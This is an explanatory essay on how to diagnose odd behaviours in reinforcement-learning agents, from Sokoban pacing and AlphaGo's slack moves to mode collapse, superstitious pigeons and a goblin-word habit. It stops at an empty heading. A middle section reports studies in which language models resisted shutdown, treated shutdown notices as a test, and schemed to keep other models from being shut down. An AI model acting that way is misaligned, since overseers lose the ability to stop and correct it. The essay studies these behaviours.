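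Training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, so the 10 points for finishing were worth about 4.0 at the start of the level if the agent finished at step 30, and about 3.3 if it finished at step 36. Counting the finishing reward alone, pacing that delays the finish by six steps increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of finishing by about a fifth, for example from 50 to 60 percent. Pacing should therefore reduce the expected reward on easy levels and increase it on some hard ones.

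Changes during training roughly match this. The benefit from free thinking time appeared within the first 70 million of about 2 billion training steps. It then kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate that the network came to need less thinking time on easier levels and got better at pacing when it needed more.

A smaller penalty for standing still than for moving would test whether extra time to think is worth the lost reward. If it is, an agent trained with these rewards should learn to stand still at the start of difficult levels. If the agent never waits, the original cycles look more like waste that training had failed to remove.

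*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (ICLR 2026) explains how an extra step can improve a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's memory works like a stack of maps of the board, many of which they call path channels. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing the memory in the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5 percent. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3 percent.

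The network builds its plan by lengthening paths on these maps, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Small patterns of weights, called plan extension kernels, add a few squares to the paths in each round of computation, and the network runs three rounds per step. When a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the bad stretch. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. An extra step on the board therefore gives the network three more rounds in which to connect a box to a target, remove a dead end or settle on a route. Taufeeque and colleagues mainly analyzed one trained network, but found the same kernels and competition between routes in four others.

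Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the values in the path channels do not reflect the step penalty, although training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each step. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box to its target sooner, and the researchers were able to exploit this to make the network take the longer of two routes. These channels therefore show no sign that the network weighs the penalty for a step against the value of more thought. If the network makes this trade-off well, that is probably because training strengthened pacing where it increased reward.

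The evidence that walking in circles gives the network useful time is strong, but the evidence that the network circles in order to get that time is weaker. Either way, most of the cycles are not noise, and trying to train them away might make the network fail some levels it now solves.

### Slack moves in Go

In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo sometimes played what Go players call slack moves once it was ahead. These moves gave up points for no visible gain, and a human player who made them might seem careless. They can be understood without inspecting AlphaGo's internals, because DeepMind had trained it on whether it won or lost, regardless of the margin.

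Suppose that one move gives a 99 percent chance of winning by one point, and another gives a 97 percent chance of winning by twenty. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average rewards are

$$0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.97 - 0.03 = 0.94$$

Suppose a game-playing program is rewarded only for winning, and it must choose between a move that wins 99% of games by one point and a move that wins 97% by twenty. The first move is better, although it gives up nineteen points in almost every game. If the reward were the margin instead, and every lost game were lost by one point, the second move would be better, averaging 19.37 points against 0.98 for the first. The slack move serves a purpose because it gives up points, which are worth nothing in themselves to this program, for a smaller risk of losing.

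If AlphaGo played slack moves to protect its lead, it should stop giving up points this way in even games, where a few points may decide the result. A program trained to maximise its margin should not give up points so readily even when it is far ahead. If AlphaGo had given up points just as readily in close games, protecting a lead could not have been the reason.

### Language models that resist shutdown

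The purpose behind an action is harder to establish when the agent is a language model and the action looks dangerous. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models resisted shutdown in the middle of a task. The report attracted attention because self-preservation is the standard example of instrumental convergence.

According to Thorstad, Palisade's researchers gave thirteen leading models a list of math problems in the fullest version of the study, published in 2026. The models had to request each new problem with a command. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still went on to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

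Telling the models to comply with shutdown greatly reduced resistance in two of the three, to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but Grok 4's rate fell only to 72 percent. It dropped to 2 percent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, however, reports that stricter prompting in Palisade's tests raised Grok 4's rate from 93 to 97 percent. Palisade varied both the wording of the instructions and their place in the prompt, so figures from different versions are not directly comparable. According to Live Science, Palisade considered survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as explanations but held that these "can't be the whole explanation".

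*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a re-analysis by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, focuses on ambiguity. It describes a similar set-up, tested mainly on the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect a series of problems and then submit all its answers. At the third problem, a message told it that the next request would trigger a shutdown, which would prevent it from submitting anything. The team counted the model as complying only if it made that request immediately, without looking around first, so these rates are not comparable with Palisade's. The table gives the results from 1,000 runs in each condition.

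| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Clear instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown message only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

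OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. Even a perfect record over 1,000 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent. Google DeepMind's team does not claim that its instructions would work in other settings.

The last condition tells us most about why models resist shutdown. A model that resists in order to finish its task has no reason to do so after submitting its answers, whereas a model that treats staying in operation as an end in itself has as much reason as before. The models' full compliance therefore suggests that they resisted in order to finish the task, although they could still have a preference for survival that is too weak to override an instruction.

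Evidence from clearer instructions is different, because they give the model a stronger reason to comply but leave its reason for avoiding shutdown in place. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that a model might well see shutdown as an obstacle to its goals and still give more weight to an explicit order. One of the post's authors accepted that the models may have reasoned that a shutdown would stop them from completing their task. He called this narrow instrumental convergence and considered it less worrying than a general tendency, acquired in training, to preserve oneself whatever the task. The commenter replied that the difference matters little for the risk, because a model that concludes separately in each task that shutdown would get in its way will resist in all of them.

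The two sides disagree more about what to fear than about the experiment. Ambiguity and instrumental reasoning can both be part of the explanation. A shutdown would stop the model from finishing its task, which gives it a reason to resist, and unclear instructions let it act on that reason. The author's more hopeful view depends on developers being able to set a model's priorities reliably by stating them, in which case a clear instruction can remove the problem. But people will not foresee every conflict between a task and their other wishes, and the commenter doubted that anyone could list all the exceptions in a prompt.

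Gemini's written reasoning suggests a further purpose, which is to pass what it takes to be a test. In 33 percent of the noncompliant runs in the original setting, the reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Among the smaller number of failures after advance notice, this rose to 89 percent. One participant in the discussion compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might reasonably assume that the puzzle is to get the key anyway.

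Thorstad adds that Palisade's study used a single task with nothing serious at stake, and that persistent resistance came largely from one model of thirteen. He concludes that the study gives little support to the fear that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would cause a catastrophe. That is a fair judgement of one study, but it does not count against the narrower finding that models sometimes put a task ahead of a shutdown.

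*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down* (Kahn, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study from March 2026 in which scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. This fits the view that earlier models resisted shutdown for the sake of their tasks. But Kahn also reports experiments from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which seven models acted to keep other AI models from being shut down, even though their prompts had no such emphasis. Protecting the other model did not help with the assigned task, and completing that task faithfully would have led to the other model's shutdown.

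This behavior can't be explained as a means of completing the task. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team does not know why the models behave this way. Possible explanations include role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. Gemini 3 Pro resisted its own shutdown in 31 percent of trials on average when another model was present, but in only 1 percent when it was alone. Some models reasoned that they had to survive for their partner's sake, so what looked like self-preservation may partly have been an attempt to protect another model, or to play a loyal partner in a story.

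### Removing the need

The Sokoban and shutdown experiments share a method. An action that serves a purpose gets the agent something or protects something it could lose. An investigator can provide that thing another way, or remove the agent's need for it, and see whether the action stops. *Why Did My Model Do That*, a post on diagnosing misbehaviour in language models, calls careful changes to the prompt or environment by far its most effective way of checking a suspected motive. In one such investigation, these changes produced evidence against self-preservation as the motive of DeepSeek's model R1. The researchers were less sure about the same result in o3 because they could not see its full reasoning.

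The main difficulty, as the post acknowledges, is knowing everything that a change to the test alters. Moving the shutdown message to the end of the task removed the conflict with the task, but it may also have made the situation look less like a puzzle. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting instructions and unintended hints can produce behaviour that looks interesting but reflects only the design of the test. In the Berkeley experiments, the documents describing a friendly history between two models could be such hints.

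Suppose the investigator suspects that the warehouse robot circles to see into its blind spot. As in the Sokoban experiment, the investigator could supply what the robot would gain from the odd action, in this case by holding it still and feeding it the images its own camera would have recorded during a full turn. If the robot circles in order to look behind itself, it should then go straight to the parcel. Installing a rear camera would be a poor test, because the robot has never learned to use one.

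A second trial should use blank images for the same length of time. If the robot stops circling in that trial too, it may have needed the delay, or the interruption may have disrupted whatever triggers the turn. The investigator can also increase the need to circle, for example by placing more obstacles in the blind spot. A robot that circles to avoid collisions should then circle more often, or at least look more carefully.

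If the robot instead keeps circling after it has seen everything behind it, the blind spot isn't what sustains the circling. The circling may still serve a purpose that the investigator hasn't thought of, or it may be a habit left over from earlier in training, when it was useful. If the circling does stop, the Sokoban network's dithering is a reason for caution, because an action can depend on a need without the agent taking it to meet that need. The test is also less reliable with an agent that recognises it, because a schemer, an agent that hides its aims from its overseers, could stop the action during the test.

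## Choices the reward leaves open

If the warehouse robot's circle serves no purpose, circling may have had no effect on the robot's return. Reward shapes behaviour only through differences in return, so when two or more actions lead to the same return, something else must determine which one the agent takes.

### Six routes to one square

An agent starts in the corner of a grid and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal two squares to the right and two squares up. Every shortest route has two moves right (R) and two moves up (U), so there are six: RRUU, RURU, RUUR, URRU, URUR and UURR. They all earn the same return. An agent that always goes RRUU is optimal, and so is one that picks one of the six at random.

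Without a step penalty or discounting, the agent could walk in circles for an hour and still collect its full reward, provided that it eventually arrived. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, a four-step route returns 0.6 and a six-step route only 0.4, but the six shortest routes still tie. Indifference can therefore explain which of the shortest routes an agent takes, but it can explain a detour only where taking longer doesn't reduce the reward. It could explain the robot's circle if the reward counted parcels however long they took, but not if it counted parcels per shift.

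An agent with no preference between moves at any square can still seem to prefer some routes. If it chooses right or up with equal probability whenever both bring it closer to the goal, it takes RRUU a quarter of the time, because after two moves right it can only go up. UURR also has a probability of one quarter, and the other four routes have one eighth each. An observer might conclude that the agent prefers to keep to the edges.

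Simulated runners are a well-known possible case from outside grids. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess et al. (2017) trained several simulated bodies on difficult terrain with a simple reward based on forward progress. The bodies learned to run, jump and crouch, and the humanoid became known for flinging its arms about as it ran. A reward for moving forward leaves the arms free to move in any way that doesn't slow the runner. But swinging arms can also help with balance, so looking odd doesn't show that the movements were useless. Locking the arms and measuring the runner's speed would be a better test.

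### How chance settles a tie

A neural network starts with random weights, so an untrained agent is usually slightly more likely to go one way than the other. Researchers call a training procedure underspecified when many different models would satisfy it equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treated this as a problem for machine learning as a whole, not just RL.

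The order of experience can settle a tie even when the starting probabilities are exactly equal. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analysed how this happens in GRPO, where every correct answer in a group gets the same weight. If one correct answer turns up three times and another only once, the first gets three pushes and the second gets one. For two correct answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the expected change in their log-ratio after an update is

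$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta \, A^{+} K \left(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A^{+}$ the weight of a correct answer and $K$ the size of the group. At equal probabilities the expected change is zero, but a single group will usually contain one answer more often than the other. That creates a small gap, and the formula then makes the gap grow.

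Lochab and colleagues tested this on a toy policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the three started out equally likely, one of them came to dominate in each of five runs. One output did so three times and the other two once each. When the starting probabilities were in the ratio 4:2:1, the output that started out most likely dominated in all five runs. The dominant output in these runs was correct and so earned its reward, unlike a habit that reward strengthens by accident.

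Once every answer in a group is correct, every answer's score equals the average, so all the weights are zero and the drift stops. An agent can therefore pick up a leaning while it still sometimes fails, and keep it after it learns to succeed every time.

There is some disagreement about what causes the narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the objective of maximising expected return. However, Lochab and colleagues prove that any way of dividing probability among the correct answers achieves the maximum, so the objective doesn't favour a narrow policy over a broad one. They attribute the narrowing to this neutrality combined with the way training samples answers. Their account fits the grid better, since an agent earns no extra reward for always going RRUU.

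Large models show the same narrowing. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built problems that each have several correct solutions, and a program checks whether an answer is correct and which solution it uses. They compared Qwen2.5-3B before and after RL, using three training methods on five kinds of problem. Its correct answers became less varied in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before RL, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, that number fell to as few as 22.

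OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even more uniform. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave it 128 graph-colouring problems, eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Two answers to the same problem matched 95.1 percent of the time, whereas they would match half the time if the model chose evenly between two colourings. We can't tell from this result alone whether RL or earlier training caused the uniformity. But different models settled on different answers, which suggests that the favoured colourings are not simply better than the rest.

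### Paying for randomness

Developers can break ties on purpose by adding an entropy bonus, a reward for being unpredictable. Training then maximises the policy's average reward plus $\tau$ times its entropy, where $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(R/\tau)$, where $R$ is that answer's reward, so equally rewarded answers get equal probabilities. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and $\tau = 0.5$, the probabilities are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06.

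On the grid, if an agent keeps to the six shortest routes, a bonus for the entropy of the whole route would make it equally likely to take each one. It can't do this by tossing a fair coin at every square. After a first move to the right, two of the three remaining routes go up next, so it has to go up two times in three. Again, the agent seems to prefer one direction at that square because it is equally likely to take every route.

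The bonus works less well in practice, because it also rewards variety among wrong answers. In the toy experiment, a larger bonus moved more probability onto incorrect outputs. Lochab and colleagues also tried several bonus sizes on a small reasoning model and measured how often at least one of 64 attempts at a mathematics problem was correct. The best setting raised this from 81.85 to 82.04 percent. Their method, which rewards an even spread of probability only among correct answers, reached 84.50 percent, although accuracy on a single attempt fell from 47.1 to 45.0 percent.

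### What the pretrained model contributes

The usual penalty for drifting away from the pre-RL language model helps to preserve that model's leanings. The penalty is a multiple $\beta$ of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\pi_0$ is the original or reference model, training aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(y)] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

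*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that $R(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must have the same value for every answer, and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y) \exp\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

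So each new probability is the old one multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward, then rescaled so that the total is 1. Here is an example with $\beta = 0.5$:

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × exp(reward/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 4.43 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.22 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.015 |

Training has nearly eliminated the wrong answer, C, but A is still twice as likely as B. Weakening the penalty to $\beta = 0.1$ makes C almost disappear but leaves A and B at two to one, because training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor whatever $\beta$ is. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues give this as one reason RL leaves models with so little variety. The entropy bonus is the special case of the KL penalty in which the reference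 model gives every answer the same probability, an equivalence that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also uses.

A model can keep its old leanings even without an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that when many policies solve a new task, RL tends towards those closest to the original model in KL divergence. In the example, the closest policy that never gives answer C keeps A and B at two to one, with a divergence of 0.11 nats, compared with 0.51 for always answering A. Sampling still pushes training towards a single answer, which may explain why d'Aliberti and colleagues saw narrowing where this principle alone would predict stable ratios.

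### Leanings from before RL

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed arbitrary choices through the training of Olmo-3-7B, whose developers released a copy from each stage. They wrote 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and put each one to the model 30 times. They called the model biased on a request if it gave the same answer at least 20 times. They then embedded the same choice in 30 everyday scenarios, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation, to see whether the model favoured the same answer there.

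After pretraining, the model was biased on 17.8 percent of requests. This rose to 35.8 percent after training on example answers, 46.2 percent after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 51.5 percent after RL with checkable answers. Most of the increase came from favourites that depended on the wording. For example, after training on example answers, the model gave 42 as its random number 73 percent of the time when asked directly, but only 13 percent of the time in the scenarios. Biases that survived rewording, which Vo and colleagues call deep, rose only from 9.8 to 12.6 percent over the whole of training. One deep bias was for the monarch butterfly, which made up 100 percent of direct answers and 93 percent of answers in the scenarios.

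This suggests that most of the stable leanings existed before RL began. The deepest biases after training on example answers matched the pretrained model's favourite 62.3 percent of the time, against 20.7 percent for the shallowest, so inheritance is common but far from universal. The totals also depend on the sampling temperature of 0.6, which exaggerates leanings. It turns a two-to-one leaning between single-token answers into about three to one. The comparison between stages is more reliable because Vo and colleagues used the same temperature for all of them.

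Models can also prefer a particular label. When the options in a multiple-choice task were equally good, most of the models in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) favoured option C regardless of its content.

Pretraining can also influence the grader, because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while those built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying language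 models already differed in the same way.

To rule out differences in training data as the cause of the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data. The gap narrowed as they added comparisons, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000. Another team's pair of reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, perhaps because that team's method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

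People's comparisons presumably contain little information about whether love is greater than freedom, so the grader's preference depends partly on its base model. A language model trained against such a grader then gets more reward for one answer than for the other, even if the developers meant them to tie. An investigator who suspects that the reward favors neither alternative should therefore score both with the grader used in training.

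### Whether a small reward is enough

If only indifference lies behind a leaning, a small reward for the alternative should overcome it. The reference-model formula gives the amount. For two answers $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \exp\left(\frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

In the example, A and B become equally likely if B gets an extra reward of $0.5 \ln 2$, or about 0.35. With $\beta = 0.05$, an extra 0.035 is enough. GX-Chen and colleagues base a remedy on this calculation. They raise the reward of good but rare answers by enough to cancel the old ratio.

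When the penalty is heavy, a small reward won't overcome a strong original preference. At $\beta = 0.5$, overcoming a thousand-to-one preference takes an extra reward of about 3.5, more than three times the reward for a correct answer. The penalty can also preserve behaviour that slightly reduces reward. If the robot's original policy favoured circling by two to one and each circle reduced the reward by 0.02, training with $\beta = 0.1$ would lower the odds only to about 1.6 to one.

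A reward for the alternative also has no effect if the agent never tries it. An answer with a probability of 0.1 percent appears in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts, so training can almost never strengthen it. To address this, d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model had found and trained on all of them equally often. Averaged over the five kinds of problem, this improved both accuracy and variety at all three model sizes they tried. The method can't recover a solution the model never found.

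Attempts to remove a leaning may only partly succeed when it appears in many situations. Vo and colleagues trained Olmo on varied answers to just 60 requests, then tested it on the full set. Deep biases fell from 10.8 to 6.3 percent of requests and shallow ones from 25.0 to 14.7 percent. Vo and colleagues conclude from the smaller percentage-point drop that deep biases are harder to remove, but proportionally both kinds fell by about two fifths. Changes to the prompt alone support the conclusion better, since they cut deep biases by about 15 percent and shallow ones by 23 percent. This comparison is still rough, because a deep bias that weakens may then be counted as shallow.

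A model that favours whichever answer comes first when judging answers will sometimes pick the worse one. On the position-bias test in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 37 and GPT-4o 21, while five models from 2026 scored between 1 and 6. One would expect lower scores in the newer models if training had discouraged this bias, but the scores don't establish the cause.

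For the warehouse robot, the investigator should first check that circling does not lower the original reward. The investigator should then resume training with a small penalty for each circle, and make the robot skip the circle in some runs so that it experiences the alternative. Changing the reward without further training would not test for indifference, because a fixed policy keeps its old probabilities. If the robot stops circling, indifference remains a good explanation, although enough training could also remove a real preference. If it keeps circling after many runs in which going straight got more reward, and no strong penalty keeps it close to its old policy, indifference is not enough to explain the circling.

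## Habits that reward strengthens by accident

A robot may keep circling even though going straight now earns more, because circling happened to come before reward earlier in its training. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of an agent's earlier actions produced a reward. The basic policy-gradient rule handles this crudely by crediting every action leading up to the reward.

### One rewarded spin

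Suppose that an agent either spins or doesn't spin before a task that always pays 1. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of spinning, $\pi = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. It starts at 0, so the agent spins half the time. After a spin, the basic rule changes the parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, G \, (1 - \pi)$$

If the learning rate $\alpha$ and the return $G$ are both 1, the first spin raises $\theta$ to 0.5 and the probability of spinning to 0.62. A second spin raises the probability to 0.71, and a third to 0.76.

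After an episode without a spin, the rule changes $\theta$ by $-\alpha G \pi$, which would have lowered the probability of a spin from 0.5 to 0.38. So whichever option the agent happens to take first becomes more likely, although neither affects the reward. The agent has a 44 percent chance of making the same choice in all of the first three episodes, compared with 25 percent for a fair coin. Of two identical agents trained on the same task, one can end up spinning in almost every episode and the other in hardly any.

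Subtracting a baseline of 1 removes the effect, because the return minus the baseline is then zero and the parameter doesn't change. In practice the baseline is an estimate, and if it is too low early in training, the spin still gets some credit. Luck also matters when rewards vary. If the task succeeds half the time whatever the agent does first, the right baseline is 0.5, but a spin followed by a success still raises the probability of spinning from 0.5 to 0.56, and a spin followed by a failure lowers it to 0.44. These errors cancel out over many episodes if the learning rate is small.

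A habit that has already formed can last even when it costs reward. The average change in the parameter per episode is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \alpha \, \pi (1 - \pi) \, (G_{\text{spin}} - G_{\text{no spin}})$$

If each spin lowers the return by 0.02, the average change is −0.005 when the agent spins half the time, but only −0.0002 when it spins 99 percent of the time, because it then rarely tries not spinning. With a learning rate of 1, average changes like these would take about 100 episodes to lower the probability of spinning from 62 to 50 percent, but about 5,400 to lower it from 99 to 50 percent. An investigator who finds that circling reduces the robot's reward can therefore rule out a tie in reward between circling and not circling, but the circling may still be a habit left over from earlier in training.

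### Skinner's pigeons

Psychologists were arguing about accidental reward long before anyone trained a neural network with reward. B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) describes hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight birds developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

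Skinner's explanation is much like the spin example. A bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrives. Psychologists commonly call this adventitious reinforcement (Steele, 2019, *Superstition Experiment*). The effect was much weaker when food came once a minute, which Skinner attributed partly to the bird making more unrewarded movements between feedings.

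The habits could last a long time. After Skinner stopped the food, one bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. When he resumed the food, the hopping returned. He then withheld food until the hopping died out again, and the bird took up walking about the cage instead. If chance selects the habit, a second round should sometimes produce a different one.

### What the birds already tended to do

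In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the study and recorded what the birds did in each second between feedings. Four pigeons received free food every 12 seconds in one phase and at varying intervals averaging 8 seconds in another. Soon after eating, they turned, flapped or walked about in ways that differed from bird to bird. These movements rarely came just before food, so accidental reward can't easily explain them. Over time, all four birds came to peck at the wall around the feeder late in the interval, and they usually kept pecking until the food arrived.

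How the pecking began is a bigger problem for Skinner's explanation. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the feeder opening than on anything else, and food arrived during this act more often than during any other. Accidental reward should have strengthened it, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird had not pecked in any of its first seven sessions, then switched to pecking in the eighth.

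Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that pigeons peck when they expect food because food itself makes them peck, although they doubted this covered every case. More generally, they compared reward to natural selection, since it only selects from the range of behaviour that the animal's nature and situation supply.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tested Skinner's explanation more directly. They rewarded two pigeons for turning in circles and two for pecking the wall, then gave all four free food every 15 seconds. The trained movements declined rapidly, although they were frequent when the free food began and, by Skinner's explanation, food should often have followed them and kept them going. All four birds ended up stepping, bobbing and bumping along the wall by the feeder, as untrained birds do. In another experiment, Timberlake and Lucas withheld food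 for 12 sessions until the birds stood still. When the food returned, the birds resumed their old movements, whereas Skinner's bird had developed a new one.

In one experiment, Timberlake and Lucas cancelled feedings whenever a bird spent time near the feeder. All four birds still developed the usual wall movements at first, although three later reduced them. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent feeding brings out parts of the pigeon's natural way of looking for food. Their results also counted against Staddon and Simmelhag's explanation, because most of the birds did not peck. In *Upon Further Reflection*, Skinner still called accidental reward some of the best evidence for the power of conditioning, and suggested that people might have challenged it for that reason.

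The animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland had already met the same problem while conditioning more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for shows and advertising. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a raccoon that had to put two coins in a metal box to get food. It spent minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box, and did this more over time even though it brought no food. Pigs that had learned to carry wooden coins to a piggy bank began dropping them on the way and pushing them along with their snouts. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and didn't get enough to eat.

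Breland and Breland called this instinctive drift. Raccoons rub and wash their food, and pigs root for theirs, so the trained acts had drifted towards how each species gets food in nature. Accidental reward can't explain why the behaviour increased even though it delayed the reward. They allowed one possible exception, a chicken that only had to stand on a platform for 15 seconds but scratched at it continually, sometimes more than 10,000 times in a day. But chickens also scratch when they look for food.

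The later experiments are good evidence that accidental reward is not the main cause of what pigeons do in these cages. They provide little evidence about whether it operates in artificial agents, because researchers know the update rule for those agents. An agent that starts from random weights has no feeding instincts, so Skinner's explanation may fit it better than it fits a pigeon. A pretrained language model is more like the raccoon, because it already has tendencies when RL begins. But the Brelands' animals drifted further as training went on, even though this reduced their reward, whereas the policy-gradient rule on average makes actions that reduce the return less likely.

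### Making the outcome worthless

An investigator may want to know whether an agent now performs an action for the sake of its result, whatever the action's origin. Psychologists test this with outcome devaluation, which *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes in rats. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then takes the lever away and pairs the pellets with an injection that makes the rat sick, so the rat comes to dislike them. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

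A rat that presses to get pellets should now press less than a control rat that had the pellets and the injection on separate days. A rat that presses out of habit keeps pressing as before, even though it would refuse a pellet if offered one. The test must withhold pellets, because otherwise even a habitual rat could learn that pressing brings something unpleasant and slow down too.

Long practice often turns a goal-directed action into a habit, but this depends on how the reward is given. In experiments by Bouton's group, rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing, and only about half the tones brought any. The rats' pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, although other procedures can produce a habit in about 360. When every tone brought at least one pellet, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less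 attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that when rewards depended on the number of presses, goal-directed control seemed to grow with further training.

Habits aren't necessarily permanent. Bouton reports that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make an animal sensitive again to the value of the outcome. A single test therefore shows only how the animal acts under that test's conditions.

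An investigator could adapt the design to the warehouse robot. The robot would learn in separate sessions, in a space too narrow for circling, that parcels with a red label earn no reward. The investigator would then stop all training, return the robot to its usual aisle and show it red parcels. A second copy of the robot should go through the same sessions with red parcels that still earn reward, in case the extra training alone affects the circling. If the first robot ignores red parcels and no longer circles near them, the circling probably depended on the prospect of a delivery. If it circles and then leaves the parcel where it is, seeing a parcel is probably enough to trigger the circling.

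A robot that keeps circling in front of a worthless parcel might do so out of habit, or because it likes circling for its own sake. To tell which it is, the investigator would still need to block the robot's usual turning place with a crate.

### Creature words in the GPT-5 models

The best-documented recent case of an odd habit in a commercial language model began in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users found the newly launched GPT-5.1 overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the company to include those words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

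The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could then choose. This personality, called Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful with language and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. The instructions could account for some of this, since a playful writer uses more whimsical metaphors.

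OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

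This comparison doesn't show whether the grader's scores depended on the words themselves or on a general playfulness that came with them. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers and scoring them again, but its account reports no such test. Training can reinforce the word in either case. If the weight of an answer applies to every token in it, the word "goblin" in a playful answer gets the same credit as the joke that earned the score.

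### How the words spread

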